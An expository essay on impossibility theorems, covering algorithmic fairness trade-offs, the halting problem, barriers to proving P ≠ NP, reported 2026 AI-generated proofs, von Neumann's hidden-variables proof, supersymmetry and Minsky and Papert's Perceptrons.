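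Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and would often accept a difference of a few percentage points. They first studied accuracy in place of PPV and found that large ranges of error rates become feasible, with their formula allowing three quarters of all combinations of FPR and FNR when the base-rate gap is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.05. But this result has little bearing on Chouldechova's conflict, because equal accuracy is already compatible with equal error rates. A tool whose FPR and FNR are both 20% is right 80% of the time in any group, whatever its base rate.

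Bell and colleagues' results for PPV are more relevant. They divided each rate into hundredths and had a computer count the combinations that satisfy the identity for both groups. With no tolerance, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increases the count from 3,640 to 199,314. At a tolerance of 0.05, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps below 0.2, and they note that gaps of 0.10 to 0.15 are common in practice. However, the count includes tools that miss up to 99% of the cases they should find. Such a tool easily has similar false positive rates in both groups because it flags hardly anyone.

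The example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 is a harder test. If PPV and FNR may each differ by 0.05 between the groups, PPV can be set at 0.725 and 0.675, and FNR at 0.325 and 0.275, respectively. The false positive rates are then 0.26 and 0.15, still 0.11 apart. With a tolerance of 0.1, the same adjustment brings them to 0.22 and 0.17, which is within the tolerance. At this level of performance, a 20-point gap in base rates therefore requires a tolerance of more than five points, and ten is enough.

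Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three criteria without lowering PPV. For predictions of employment in New York, they found suitable selections at every size, whether they compared sexes or races. For results in Ukraine's national exam in Ukrainian, they found none that worked for both sexes, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% and 10.7%). Small gaps matter more when the outcome is rare, because the identity depends on the ratio p/(1 − p). The search used the true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict, so it did not establish that anyone could train a model to find fair selections.

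*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on the tolerances that risk-scoring tools need for two requirements: that scores match actual frequencies in each group, and that people with the same outcome get the same average score in both groups. The tolerances, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the base-rate gap times the tool's mean prediction error. For a gap of 0.2 and a mean error of 0.3, that is 0.06. The limit shrinks gradually to zero as either the gap or the error does, and the exact theorem's two exceptions are the cases where it reaches zero. Bell and colleagues could find so many solutions without contradicting the theorem because, with tolerances of a few points, many real groups count as nearly equal.

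Requiring exact fairness can substantially reduce accuracy in related problems too. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) studies how much accuracy is lost when two groups must receive similar predictions. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap between the groups added only about a quarter as much error as full parity did.

Researchers can also keep exact equality and drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people as changing their behaviour in response to the decision rule. In this model, a designer can choose a rule that equalises both error rates and PPV. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect tool can do this only if the base rates end up equal. The designer of a tool like COMPAS would therefore have to know in advance how people would actually respond to the rule.

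### Is every impossibility a specification?

Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further than Dardashti's suggestion that a no-go theorem shows which changes might make a goal reachable. Guo writes that "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." Guo calls a result an impossibility specification if it gives designers a boundary they can compute from observable quantities, a stated penalty for crossing it, and a constructive rule for staying within it. The main example is a depth of reasoning, estimated at 19 to 31 steps across twelve language models, beyond which accuracy collapses and further training recovers little. This result depends on an assumption about the reasoning tasks. If that assumption holds, designers can estimate the depth from a model's size and hand longer problems to an external tool.

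Guo cites Arrow's theorem and the 1985 agreement theorem as precedents with the same three features, but neither fits well. Arrow's theorem has a clear boundary at three options, but it attaches no quantity to violating a condition and gives no reason to drop one condition over another. The agreement theorem gives no probability for the endless run, and most of the constructive rules came from later work with different assumptions. Chouldechova's identity comes closest, since anyone who knows the base rates can calculate the trade-off. But it doesn't show which inequality to accept, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

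To Guo's credit, the thesis states what would weaken its claim, namely an impossibility result in AI whose only practical implication is to avoid the problem. Guo knows of none in the four areas covered. But the sixteen results in the catalogue are a poor test of the claim because they suggested it. Guo recalls noticing the pattern late, while writing up, when each result already had a design rule attached. A fair test would start from impossibility theorems that other people chose.

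Guo also says the method fails if its definition cannot exclude trivial negative results. One chapter describes an unsuccessful attempt to combine two of the specifications into a joint guarantee and lists three obstacles. Guo then counts the obstruction as another result of the same type, with a computable gap and a quantified cost. However, the chapter neither proves an impossibility nor quantifies the cost, and if an unfinished proof qualifies, the definition excludes very little.

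Another condition is that combining specifications must give stronger guarantees than any of them gives alone. One of Guo's two combined results is an upper limit on reliability, which is not a guarantee. For a system that answers questions about financial regulation, this limit is 31.1%, but the full system scored 87.4%. Guo attributes the difference to the system's other components and presents this as an observation, not a theorem.

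Nancy Lynch, one of the three who proved the agreement theorem, gave a more modest account of what such results are for. In a passage reproduced on the blog Aphyr, she says their most obvious use is to show people when to stop trying. Developers may still reasonably continue if they can settle for a system that works with high enough probability, and the theorem can then lead them to state more clearly what their system achieves. On this view, the design rule comes from the developers' willingness to accept something less, and if they can't accept less, the only advice left is to stop.

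## Theorems that rule out a class of methods

The 1985 agreement theorem covers every protocol of a certain kind, including those nobody has written yet. The most famous theorem with that reach dates from 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can answer certain questions about mechanical procedures. Textbooks now teach the result as the undecidability of the halting problem, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

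### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x. H always stops, and it correctly returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not. Anyone could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
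2. If H returns "yes", loop for ever.
3. If H returns "no", stop.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have returned "no", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have returned "yes", which is also wrong. So H cannot exist. Given any actual program that someone offers as a halting checker, we can use the same argument to write another program on which the checker gives a wrong answer or never finishes.

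Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. He proved it by reduction, showing that anyone who could check such a property could also solve the halting problem.

Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E lacks the property. (If E has it, use the opposite property, since a checker for one also decides the other.) Choose a program Q that has the property. To find out whether p stops on x, write a new program T that takes an input y, first runs p on x and ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does with y. If p stops on x, T gives the same outputs as Q and so has the property. If p never stops on x, T never gets past p, so it gives no outputs, like E,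 and lacks the property. Running the checker on T would therefore determine whether p stops on x, which no procedure can do for every p and x.

Both theorems show that no single procedure can be correct for all programs and always stop. Some authors now cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or questions about a limited run. For example, anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

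Turing also assumed unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and in principle an observer could wait to see which. For real machines the obstacle is the amount of computation this could take, because even one kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

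### Checking programs anyway

One way around the halting theorem is to accept a checker that sometimes gives no answer. Byron Cook and his colleagues built one at Microsoft, called TERMINATOR. It searches for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever, such as a counter that loses 1 each time and never drops below zero. If one quantity does not cover every path through the loop, the tool adds others until together they cover every run, or it stops without an answer. In 2006 Cook's team reported that it could handle code more than 20,000 lines long. They tested it on Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the computer.

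Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, cites TERMINATOR as a reason to think that halting is often decidable for the programs people care about, though he adds "Perhaps." His caution is justified, because it can be very hard to prove whether even a short program always halts. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It has stopped for every starting number anyone has tried, up to at least 10²⁰, but nobody has proved that it always will.

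Programmers can also restrict the language. As Lipton points out, a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must stop. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its kernel (the core that controls the hardware), but only after an automatic check that they will stop. Until 2019 the checker rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts a loop if it can trace all the paths to their end within a million instructions, so it still rejects some programs that would stop.

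Restricting a language so that every program in it stops also limits what those programs can do. No program in the language can work out the output of every other program from its text. If one could, a slightly altered version could take a program's text, work out what that program returns when given its own text, and add 1. The altered version would then have to return its own output plus 1 when given its own text, which is impossible.

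A third option is to write the program together with a proof that it is correct. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and announced it in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof that it behaves as specified is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Finding the proof was the hard part, which the team made easier by designing the kernel with the proof in mind. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because they did not need a procedure that works for every kernel. They also assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of lower-level code worked correctly.

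### P versus NP

Many problems are decidable but may take too long to solve. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip exists took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

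Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can decide. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check efficiently. The question "is there a round trip of at most 855,597 units?" belongs to NP, because the trip is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. The travelling-salesman problem of finding such trips is NP-complete, which means an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

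Problems known to be in NP sometimes turn out to be in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how three researchers in India showed this for testing whether a number is prime, by finding an efficient algorithm in 2002. Most researchers still expect that P ≠ NP, which would be an impossibility theorem about algorithms. No one has proved it yet, but researchers have proved three barrier results about ways of proving it.

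### Relativisation, and a proof that escaped it

Turing's self-contradicting program was the obvious model for a proof. With a limit on running time added, it shows that some problems need exponential time and so lie outside P. This argument runs programs and reverses their answers without examining how they work, so it still holds if every program can use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals in one step whether any string belongs to some fixed set. A proof *relativises* if it holds for every oracle.

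In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle A with which P and NP are equal and an oracle B with which they differ. A relativising proof has to hold with every oracle, so it cannot show that P ≠ NP, which is false with A, or that P = NP, which is false with B.

For A they could use a problem so hard that access to its answers makes P and NP equally powerful. They built B so that no efficient program can tell whether B contains a string of a given length n. With oracle B this question is in NP, because any such string is a certificate that can be checked with one query. The construction handles the efficient programs one at a time and assigns each a new length n, large enough that the program cannot query all 2ⁿ strings. For example, a program limited to n² steps can query at most 400 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20. The construction runs the program and keeps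 every string of length n that it queries out of B. If the program answers that B has no string of that length, the construction adds one that the program did not query. If the program answers that B has one, the construction leaves them all out, so the program is wrong in both cases.

In their blog post *No-Go Theorems* (2013), Lipton and Ken Regan advise anyone who thinks they have settled P versus NP to check first that their proof does not relativise. Gerhard Woeginger's web page listed 116 claimed solutions by September 2016. In *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), Regan counts 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. The barrier applies to a proof as a whole, so a valid proof may contain relativising steps as long as at least one step does not relativise.

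Around 1990 researchers found such a step while studying interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited time and access to random numbers questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found an oracle with which no such checker can reliably confirm that a logical formula has no solution. Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan then showed that a checker can do this without an oracle, and Adi Shamir extended their method to prove IP = PSPACE. This means interactive proofs can verify the answers to exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

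Their method turns formulas into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These polynomials also have values when x and y are numbers like 5. Those values have no meaning in logic, but they help to catch a dishonest prover. Suppose the prover claims, correctly, that "x or y" has three solutions.

1. The checker asks for the polynomial's sum over y = 0 and y = 1, as a function g of x. An honest prover sends g(x) = x + 1. Since g(0) + g(1) = 3, this agrees with the claim.
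2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The remaining polynomial is 5 − 4y, and its values at y = 0 and y = 1 should add up to g(5) = 6. They do, since 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The checker then picks a random value for y and evaluates the original polynomial directly.

A prover who claims four solutions has to send a different line in the first step, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different lines meet at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a random x. If x = 5, the prover is committed to 11 when the true value is 6, and must send another false polynomial in the next round. The final direct evaluation almost always reveals the lie. In practice the checker does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. With 100 variables, about 100 rounds replace 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

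The proof does not relativise because it needs a formula that can be turned into a polynomial, and an arbitrary oracle has none.

### Natural proofs and algebrisation

Researchers can also look inside a computation by studying circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Every problem in P has circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the input, so P ≠ NP would follow if some problem in NP needed larger circuits. In the 1980s researchers proved such lower bounds for several weak types of circuit. In 1994 Alexander Razborov, who had proved some of the best of these bounds, and Steven Rudich showed why the approach had stalled.

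They noticed that these proofs relied on a property that the hard function has, and that the property met three conditions:

- *Useful*: no function with small circuits has the property.
- *Constructive*: given the complete table of a function's values, a computer can check for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table. (For n inputs the table has 2ⁿ entries, or 1,024 when n = 10.)
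- *Large*: a substantial share of all functions have the property.

A proof that uses such a property is *natural*. For example, randomly setting most inputs of a circuit with a fixed number of layers usually makes the function it computes very simple. But the parity function, which tests whether the number of ones is odd, still depends on every remaining input. Most functions resist simplification in the same way, so this resistance is a large property.

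A natural property that worked against all small circuits would be a test for randomness, since a random function would often have the property while a function with small circuits never would. But cryptographers believe that *pseudorandom functions* exist, which small circuits can compute and no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. If these functions have k-bit secret keys and resist tests of up to 2^(k^ε) steps, for some fixed ε > 0, no natural proof can establish the lower bound needed for P ≠ NP.

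Unlike relativisation, this barrier is conditional, but it is still awkward because most people who believe that P ≠ NP also believe that pseudorandom functions exist. A natural proof needs an efficient way to recognise functions that have no small circuits, so the barrier also led researchers to ask how hard that recognition is. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes the resulting subfield, meta-complexity, which has linked such questions to the detection of hidden patterns in apparently random data.

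After IP = PSPACE, researchers combined polynomials with Turing-style arguments to prove some lower bounds that neither of the first two barriers blocks. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this combination cannot settle P versus NP either. They gave some of the programs access to an extended oracle, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on zeros and ones and also has values at other numbers. The known results based on polynomials still hold in this setting, so they said that these results *algebrise*. But P and NP are equal for some choices of oracle and extension and different for others. A proof in either direction therefore needs a step that does not algebrise.

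Ryan Williams supplied one in 2010, for a much easier question. He considered ACC circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and include gates that test whether the number of ones is divisible by some fixed number. He proved that small circuits of this type cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the version of NP in which certificates and checking time may be exponentially long. The proof has three steps:

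1. Find an algorithm that decides whether an ACC circuit ever outputs 1 and is slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs.
2. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has small ACC circuits. Then small circuits can also describe the exponentially long certificates.
3. Guess such a circuit and check it with the fast algorithm. This solves the hardest problems in NEXP faster than a theorem in the style of Turing's allows, which is a contradiction.

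The proof neither relativises nor algebrises, because the fast algorithm depends on the internal structure of ACC circuits. It also isn't natural, because it never identifies a property that a large share of functions have. A year earlier, Lipton had argued that when a proof rules out methods of type X, people should look outside X. Williams did so by using an algorithm, normally evidence that a problem is easy, to prove that another problem is hard. However, NEXP is believed to be far larger than NP, and ACC circuits are thought to be much weaker than general ones. In 2018, Williams and Cody Murray proved a similar theorem for a class only somewhat larger than NP.

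### What researchers expected

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his colleagues three times on how they think the question will be resolved. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, 2019) compares the results.

| Poll published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Expect an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 62 |
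| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 81 |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 84 |

Gasarch's three polls are weak evidence of any change in belief about P versus NP, because the respondents were volunteers and not the same people each time. The share who believe that P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%. But 22 people said in 2002 that they did not know, and in 2019 nobody gave that answer. Among those who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87%, 91% and 88%. Gasarch suspects that the field has matured, but he also switched in the third poll from free-form email to an online form, which may have discouraged other answers.

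Their forecasts of the date were poor. In the first poll, 17 people expected an answer by the end of 2019. The share who expected one before 2100 fell in 2012 and recovered in 2019, which amazed Gasarch because he saw little or no progress in between. When he tells friends and family about progress on ruling out techniques, he says, "they just laugh at me". He also asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine that three eminent theorists told them the question had been settled, without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 still expected P ≠ NP, even though a proof seemed remote.

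### The question in late 2026

In June 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog *Computational Complexity* that nobody yet had a viable approach to P versus NP. He advised readers to try something far simpler, such as proving that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time, and predicted that they would fail at that too. He also warned them against using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, because complexity theory is messy to formalise.

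Within six months, AI systems had produced two results close to the question. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables, and the hypothesis is that the worst-case time to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published a Lean proof and an algorithm that it says takes less than exponential time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (2026) reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic also claimed a refutation.

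Even if correct, the claimed refutation doesn't show that P = NP. A running time of 2^√n, for example, grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn) with c above zero but faster than any polynomial. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, joined Williams to organise an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) quotes their warning not to take their involvement as certification.

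The claim matters for negative results because hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to argue that some problem has no fast algorithm. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* (2026). The derivations in those papers would still be valid, but they would no longer show that the problems are hard. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis. His method turns faster satisfiability algorithms into lower bounds, so the new algorithm could help prove other problems hard.

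The natural-proofs barrier also depends on an unproved hardness assumption, but a faster 3-SAT algorithm does not necessarily refute that assumption. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis without breaking pseudorandom functions that resist attacks taking 2^(k^ε) steps.

The second result is a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but VP ≠ VNP implies that there are none for the permanent. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old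 Math Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked its proof. Lean confirms that the formal statements follow from their premises, but people still have to check that those statements match the claims in the paper.

Anthropic's paper states that it does not resolve P versus NP. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that, if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, a slightly strengthened version of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP. Nobody has proved an implication in the other direction. The natural-proofs barrier is also less of an obstacle for polynomials, because cryptographers have weaker evidence that pseudorandom polynomials exist. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the results may bring a solution closer, but that solving the problem will probably take new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*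 (2026). Aaronson was more excited and felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). In early December, Eurasia Review noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed P versus NP as unsolved.

One respondent to Gasarch's third poll, Oliver Friedman, predicted that a neural network would find the proof and that humans would be able to verify every step without any intuition for why it was true. Mathematicians had a similar experience in September 2026 with OpenAI's 166-page solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They believed the proof was correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that, as it stood, "the paper doesn't teach us much" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems.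 Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). If a proof of P ≠ NP were like this, researchers might accept it well before they understood how it avoided the three barriers.

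## No-go theorems that were read too broadly, and one that held

Complexity theorists can state exactly which proofs each of their three barriers blocks. Physicists were less careful with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. For about thirty years, many of them believed it ruled out a whole kind of theory, even after a working example was published in 1952.

### Von Neumann's premise about averages

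Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Physicists can prepare many electrons in exactly the same way, measure the spin of each along the same axis, and get +1 for some and −1 for others (in suitable units). Perhaps the electrons differed all along in ways the theory leaves out. Physicists call such properties hidden variables, and anyone who knew them could predict every result.

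Von Neumann asked whether hidden variables could divide electrons into groups so that, for any measurement, all members of a group would give the same result. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) lists the four assumptions von Neumann made. Two concern operators, the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities in quantum mechanics. Each operator has a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, which are the possible results of measuring the quantity it represents.

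- If a quantity can never be negative, its average is not negative either.
- Averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together.
- If an operator represents a quantity, then the square of the operator represents the square of the quantity, and likewise for other functions.
- The sum of two operators represents the sum of the two quantities.

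From these he proved that no group of electrons can be free of variation in every quantity.

A much shorter argument, which Bell pointed out in the 1960s, shows the problem. A spin measured along x or y is +1 or −1, but the sum of the two operators has eigenvalues of +√2 and −√2. In a group without variation, the average of a quantity is the value that every member has, so if averages add, the values must add too. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, not ±√2.

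To find the sum, physicists measure the spin along the line midway between x and y and multiply by √2. They can't add an x result to a y result, because measuring one disturbs the other. If they prepare electrons whose spin along the midway line is always +1, the sum is always 1.41. Measurements along x and y each average 0.71, so the averages add correctly although the individual results cannot. The second assumption holds for every collection of electrons that quantum mechanics describes. Von Neumann also applied it to the groups that hidden variables would pick out, where he had no evidence for it.

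### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, published this objection in 1935. *Hidden Variables* (2024) reconstructs her argument. Von Neumann had recognised that the sum of two quantities has no obvious meaning if nobody can measure them together, so he needed a separate reason to think that the average of the sum equals the sum of the averages. The quantum formula for averages provides that reason, but only for systems that share a quantum state. Nobody had shown that the formula still holds for systems that also share some undiscovered property. Hermann wrote that von Neumann had introduced, "without justification, a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven".

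Physicists ignored Grete Hermann and kept accepting von Neumann's proof because of his reputation, according to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014). *Grete Hermann* (2008) notes that they continued to cite the proof widely. As late as 1963, Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote that it had given the question of hidden variables an "early and rather decisive answer".

By then the American physicist David Bohm had published a hidden-variable theory that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In his 1952 theory, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a box with reflecting walls is at rest until its momentum is measured. The measurement changes the wave and sets the particle moving, so it gives one of two equal and opposite values, each half the time, rather than the particle's earlier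 momentum of zero.

The Northern Irish physicist John Bell could not read von Neumann's German, and for a while he was inclined to take Max Born's word that the proof was sound, according to *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics*. Bohm's theory showed him that something had to be wrong. In a paper published in 1966 he identified the additivity of averages as the faulty premise, apparently without knowing of Hermann's work. He also built a hidden-variable model for a single spin. A simple version goes like this:

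1. Let the unit vector n be the direction along which the spin is certain to be +1. Give each electron a hidden unit vector m that points in a random direction.
2. A measurement along direction a gives +1 if (m + n)·a is positive, and −1 otherwise.
3. Since m·a is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, the result is +1 with probability (1 + n·a)/2, exactly as quantum mechanics predicts.

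Physicists measure the sum of an electron's x and y spins by measuring its spin along the direction midway between x and y and multiplying the result by √2. For an individual electron, this never equals the x result plus the y result, but the averages over many electrons do add, which is all that is needed to agree with experiments.

### What von Neumann did exclude

Bell later told a magazine that the proof was "not merely false but foolish". The physicist David Mermin agrees in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018), an updated version of his 1993 article, and wonders whether the people who cited the proof had ever studied it.

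Bub thinks this is unfair. On his reading, von Neumann used the rule that averages add to define the sum of two quantities that can't be measured together, rather than assuming that the rule holds for them. Von Neumann's own example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which is the sum of one term that depends on its momentum and another that depends on its position. Physicists find the energy from the light the atom emits, not by measuring the two terms and adding them. If the rule is a definition, it cannot be false, so a hidden-variable theory has to give up the match between physical quantities and operators instead. Bub concludes that von Neumann excluded theories in which measurements reveal properties that particles already have and the quantum operators represent those properties. Bohm's theory is not of this kind, because in it a momentum measurement doesn't reveal the momentum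 the particle had before. Dennis Dieks defends von Neumann along similar lines in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018).

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that the fourth assumption already defines the sum as the quantity that the sum of the operators represents. The rule about averages is then a further claim, which can be false. A hidden-variable theory can drop this rule for the hidden groups and keep it for the whole collection without changing the predictions of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann never considered this option, and wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for any other description to be possible.

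Much of this dispute is about what von Neumann meant. The sentence is true if it means only that the match with operators would fail, as Bub reads it, but Jauch and Piron evidently took it to mean much more. On either reading, the theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, so it never showed that hidden variables are impossible.

Bell also proved a better theorem, which requires averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together. For every system more complex than a single spin, it still rules out groups whose members all give the same result for any given measurement. Bell then questioned the proof's premise that a measurement's result doesn't depend on what else is measured at the same time. Bohm's theory violates that premise as well.

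### The premise Coleman and Mandula did not list

In the 1960s, some physicists hoped to combine spacetime symmetries with internal ones. Spacetime symmetries mean that an experiment gives the same result if we move it, turn it round or perform it on a steadily moving train. Internal symmetries relate types of particle. For example, the strong nuclear force barely changes if we swap protons for neutrons. Physicists had grouped particles with different spins into one family, but only in a theory that ignored relativity. When they failed to extend that theory to include relativity, some began to prove that this was impossible.

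Dardashti describes three of these theorems. In 1964 William McGlinn showed that if rotations and changes of speed leave an internal symmetry unaffected, then shifts in space and time do too, so the two kinds of symmetry remain separate. A year later Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh found that some mixtures are mathematically possible but have physically unreasonable features, such as more than four independent directions in which to shift an experiment. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula proved a more general theorem about the symmetries of particle collisions. Two of its five conditions are that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass and that any two particles scatter off each other at almost all energies.

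Their theorem ended most of the work on combining the symmetries. They called their fifth condition, a requirement on how to write the symmetries mathematically, "both technical and ugly", and hoped that others would weaken or remove it. But the way round the theorem was to relax an assumption they had not listed, that symmetries form a Lie algebra.

In a Lie algebra, two members A and B combine as AB − BA, which measures how much their order matters, and the result must also be a member. In a *graded* Lie algebra, some pairs combine as AB + BA instead. Mathematicians had described graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s. These algebras allow symmetries that change a particle's spin by half a unit, and combining two of these symmetries can produce a shift in space and time. Physicists call this supersymmetry, and it permits the mixing that Coleman and Mandula had seemed to forbid.

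Three groups discovered supersymmetry independently, and none was looking for a gap in the Coleman–Mandula theorem. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, who published in 1971, wanted to explain why the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov wanted a theory of the neutrino. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional model from string theory to four dimensions. None of their first papers mentioned the theorem. Wess and Zumino later noticed the apparent conflict and addressed it in a footnote to their second paper.

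This complicates Dardashti's "go theorem" reading, because in his main example nobody used the theorem to find the premise to change. Even if physicists had checked each premise, they might have missed this one, because it was built into their usual way of describing symmetry. The theorem became more useful once they knew about the exception. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius repeated the analysis with graded algebras allowed, and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only new possibility. This mathematical result does not show that nature is supersymmetric.

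### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known case in artificial intelligence is *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about an early type of neural network. A perceptron has detectors, each of which takes input from part of a picture. It multiplies the detectors' outputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after mistakes.

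Suppose the picture has only two dots, each detector looks at one dot, and the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one dot is black. Call the weights v and w and the threshold t.

1. With no black dots the total is 0, and the answer should be "no", so t is at least 0.
2. With one black dot the answer should be "yes", so v and w must each exceed t.
3. With two black dots the answer should be "no", so v + w must not exceed t. But step 2 makes v + w greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative.

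No choice of weights works. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. A perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its detectors covers the entire picture. It can tell whether a black shape is in one piece only if some detectors cover more and more dots as the picture grows. A perceptron made of small, local detectors can do neither, however long it trains.

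These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer solves the two-dot problem. One unit detects "at least one black dot", another detects "two black dots", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. In 1969 researchers lacked a good method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert's view of them was an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", not a theorem, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Developers still use it to train today's large AI models.

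Several leading neural-network groups had changed direction before the book appeared in 1969, according to a 1996 account by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. Researchers already knew that single-layer machines were limited, and these groups moved on because they could not train deeper ones. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to signal processing, and the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute to a robot that reasoned with symbols. US funding was also going mainly to symbolic AI, the rival approach that Minsky favoured. Popular histories often blame the book for the collapse of neural-network research in the 1970s, though some work continued through the decade. Olazaran argues that the success of symbolic AI led people to read the book as proof that the whole neural-network approach had failed.

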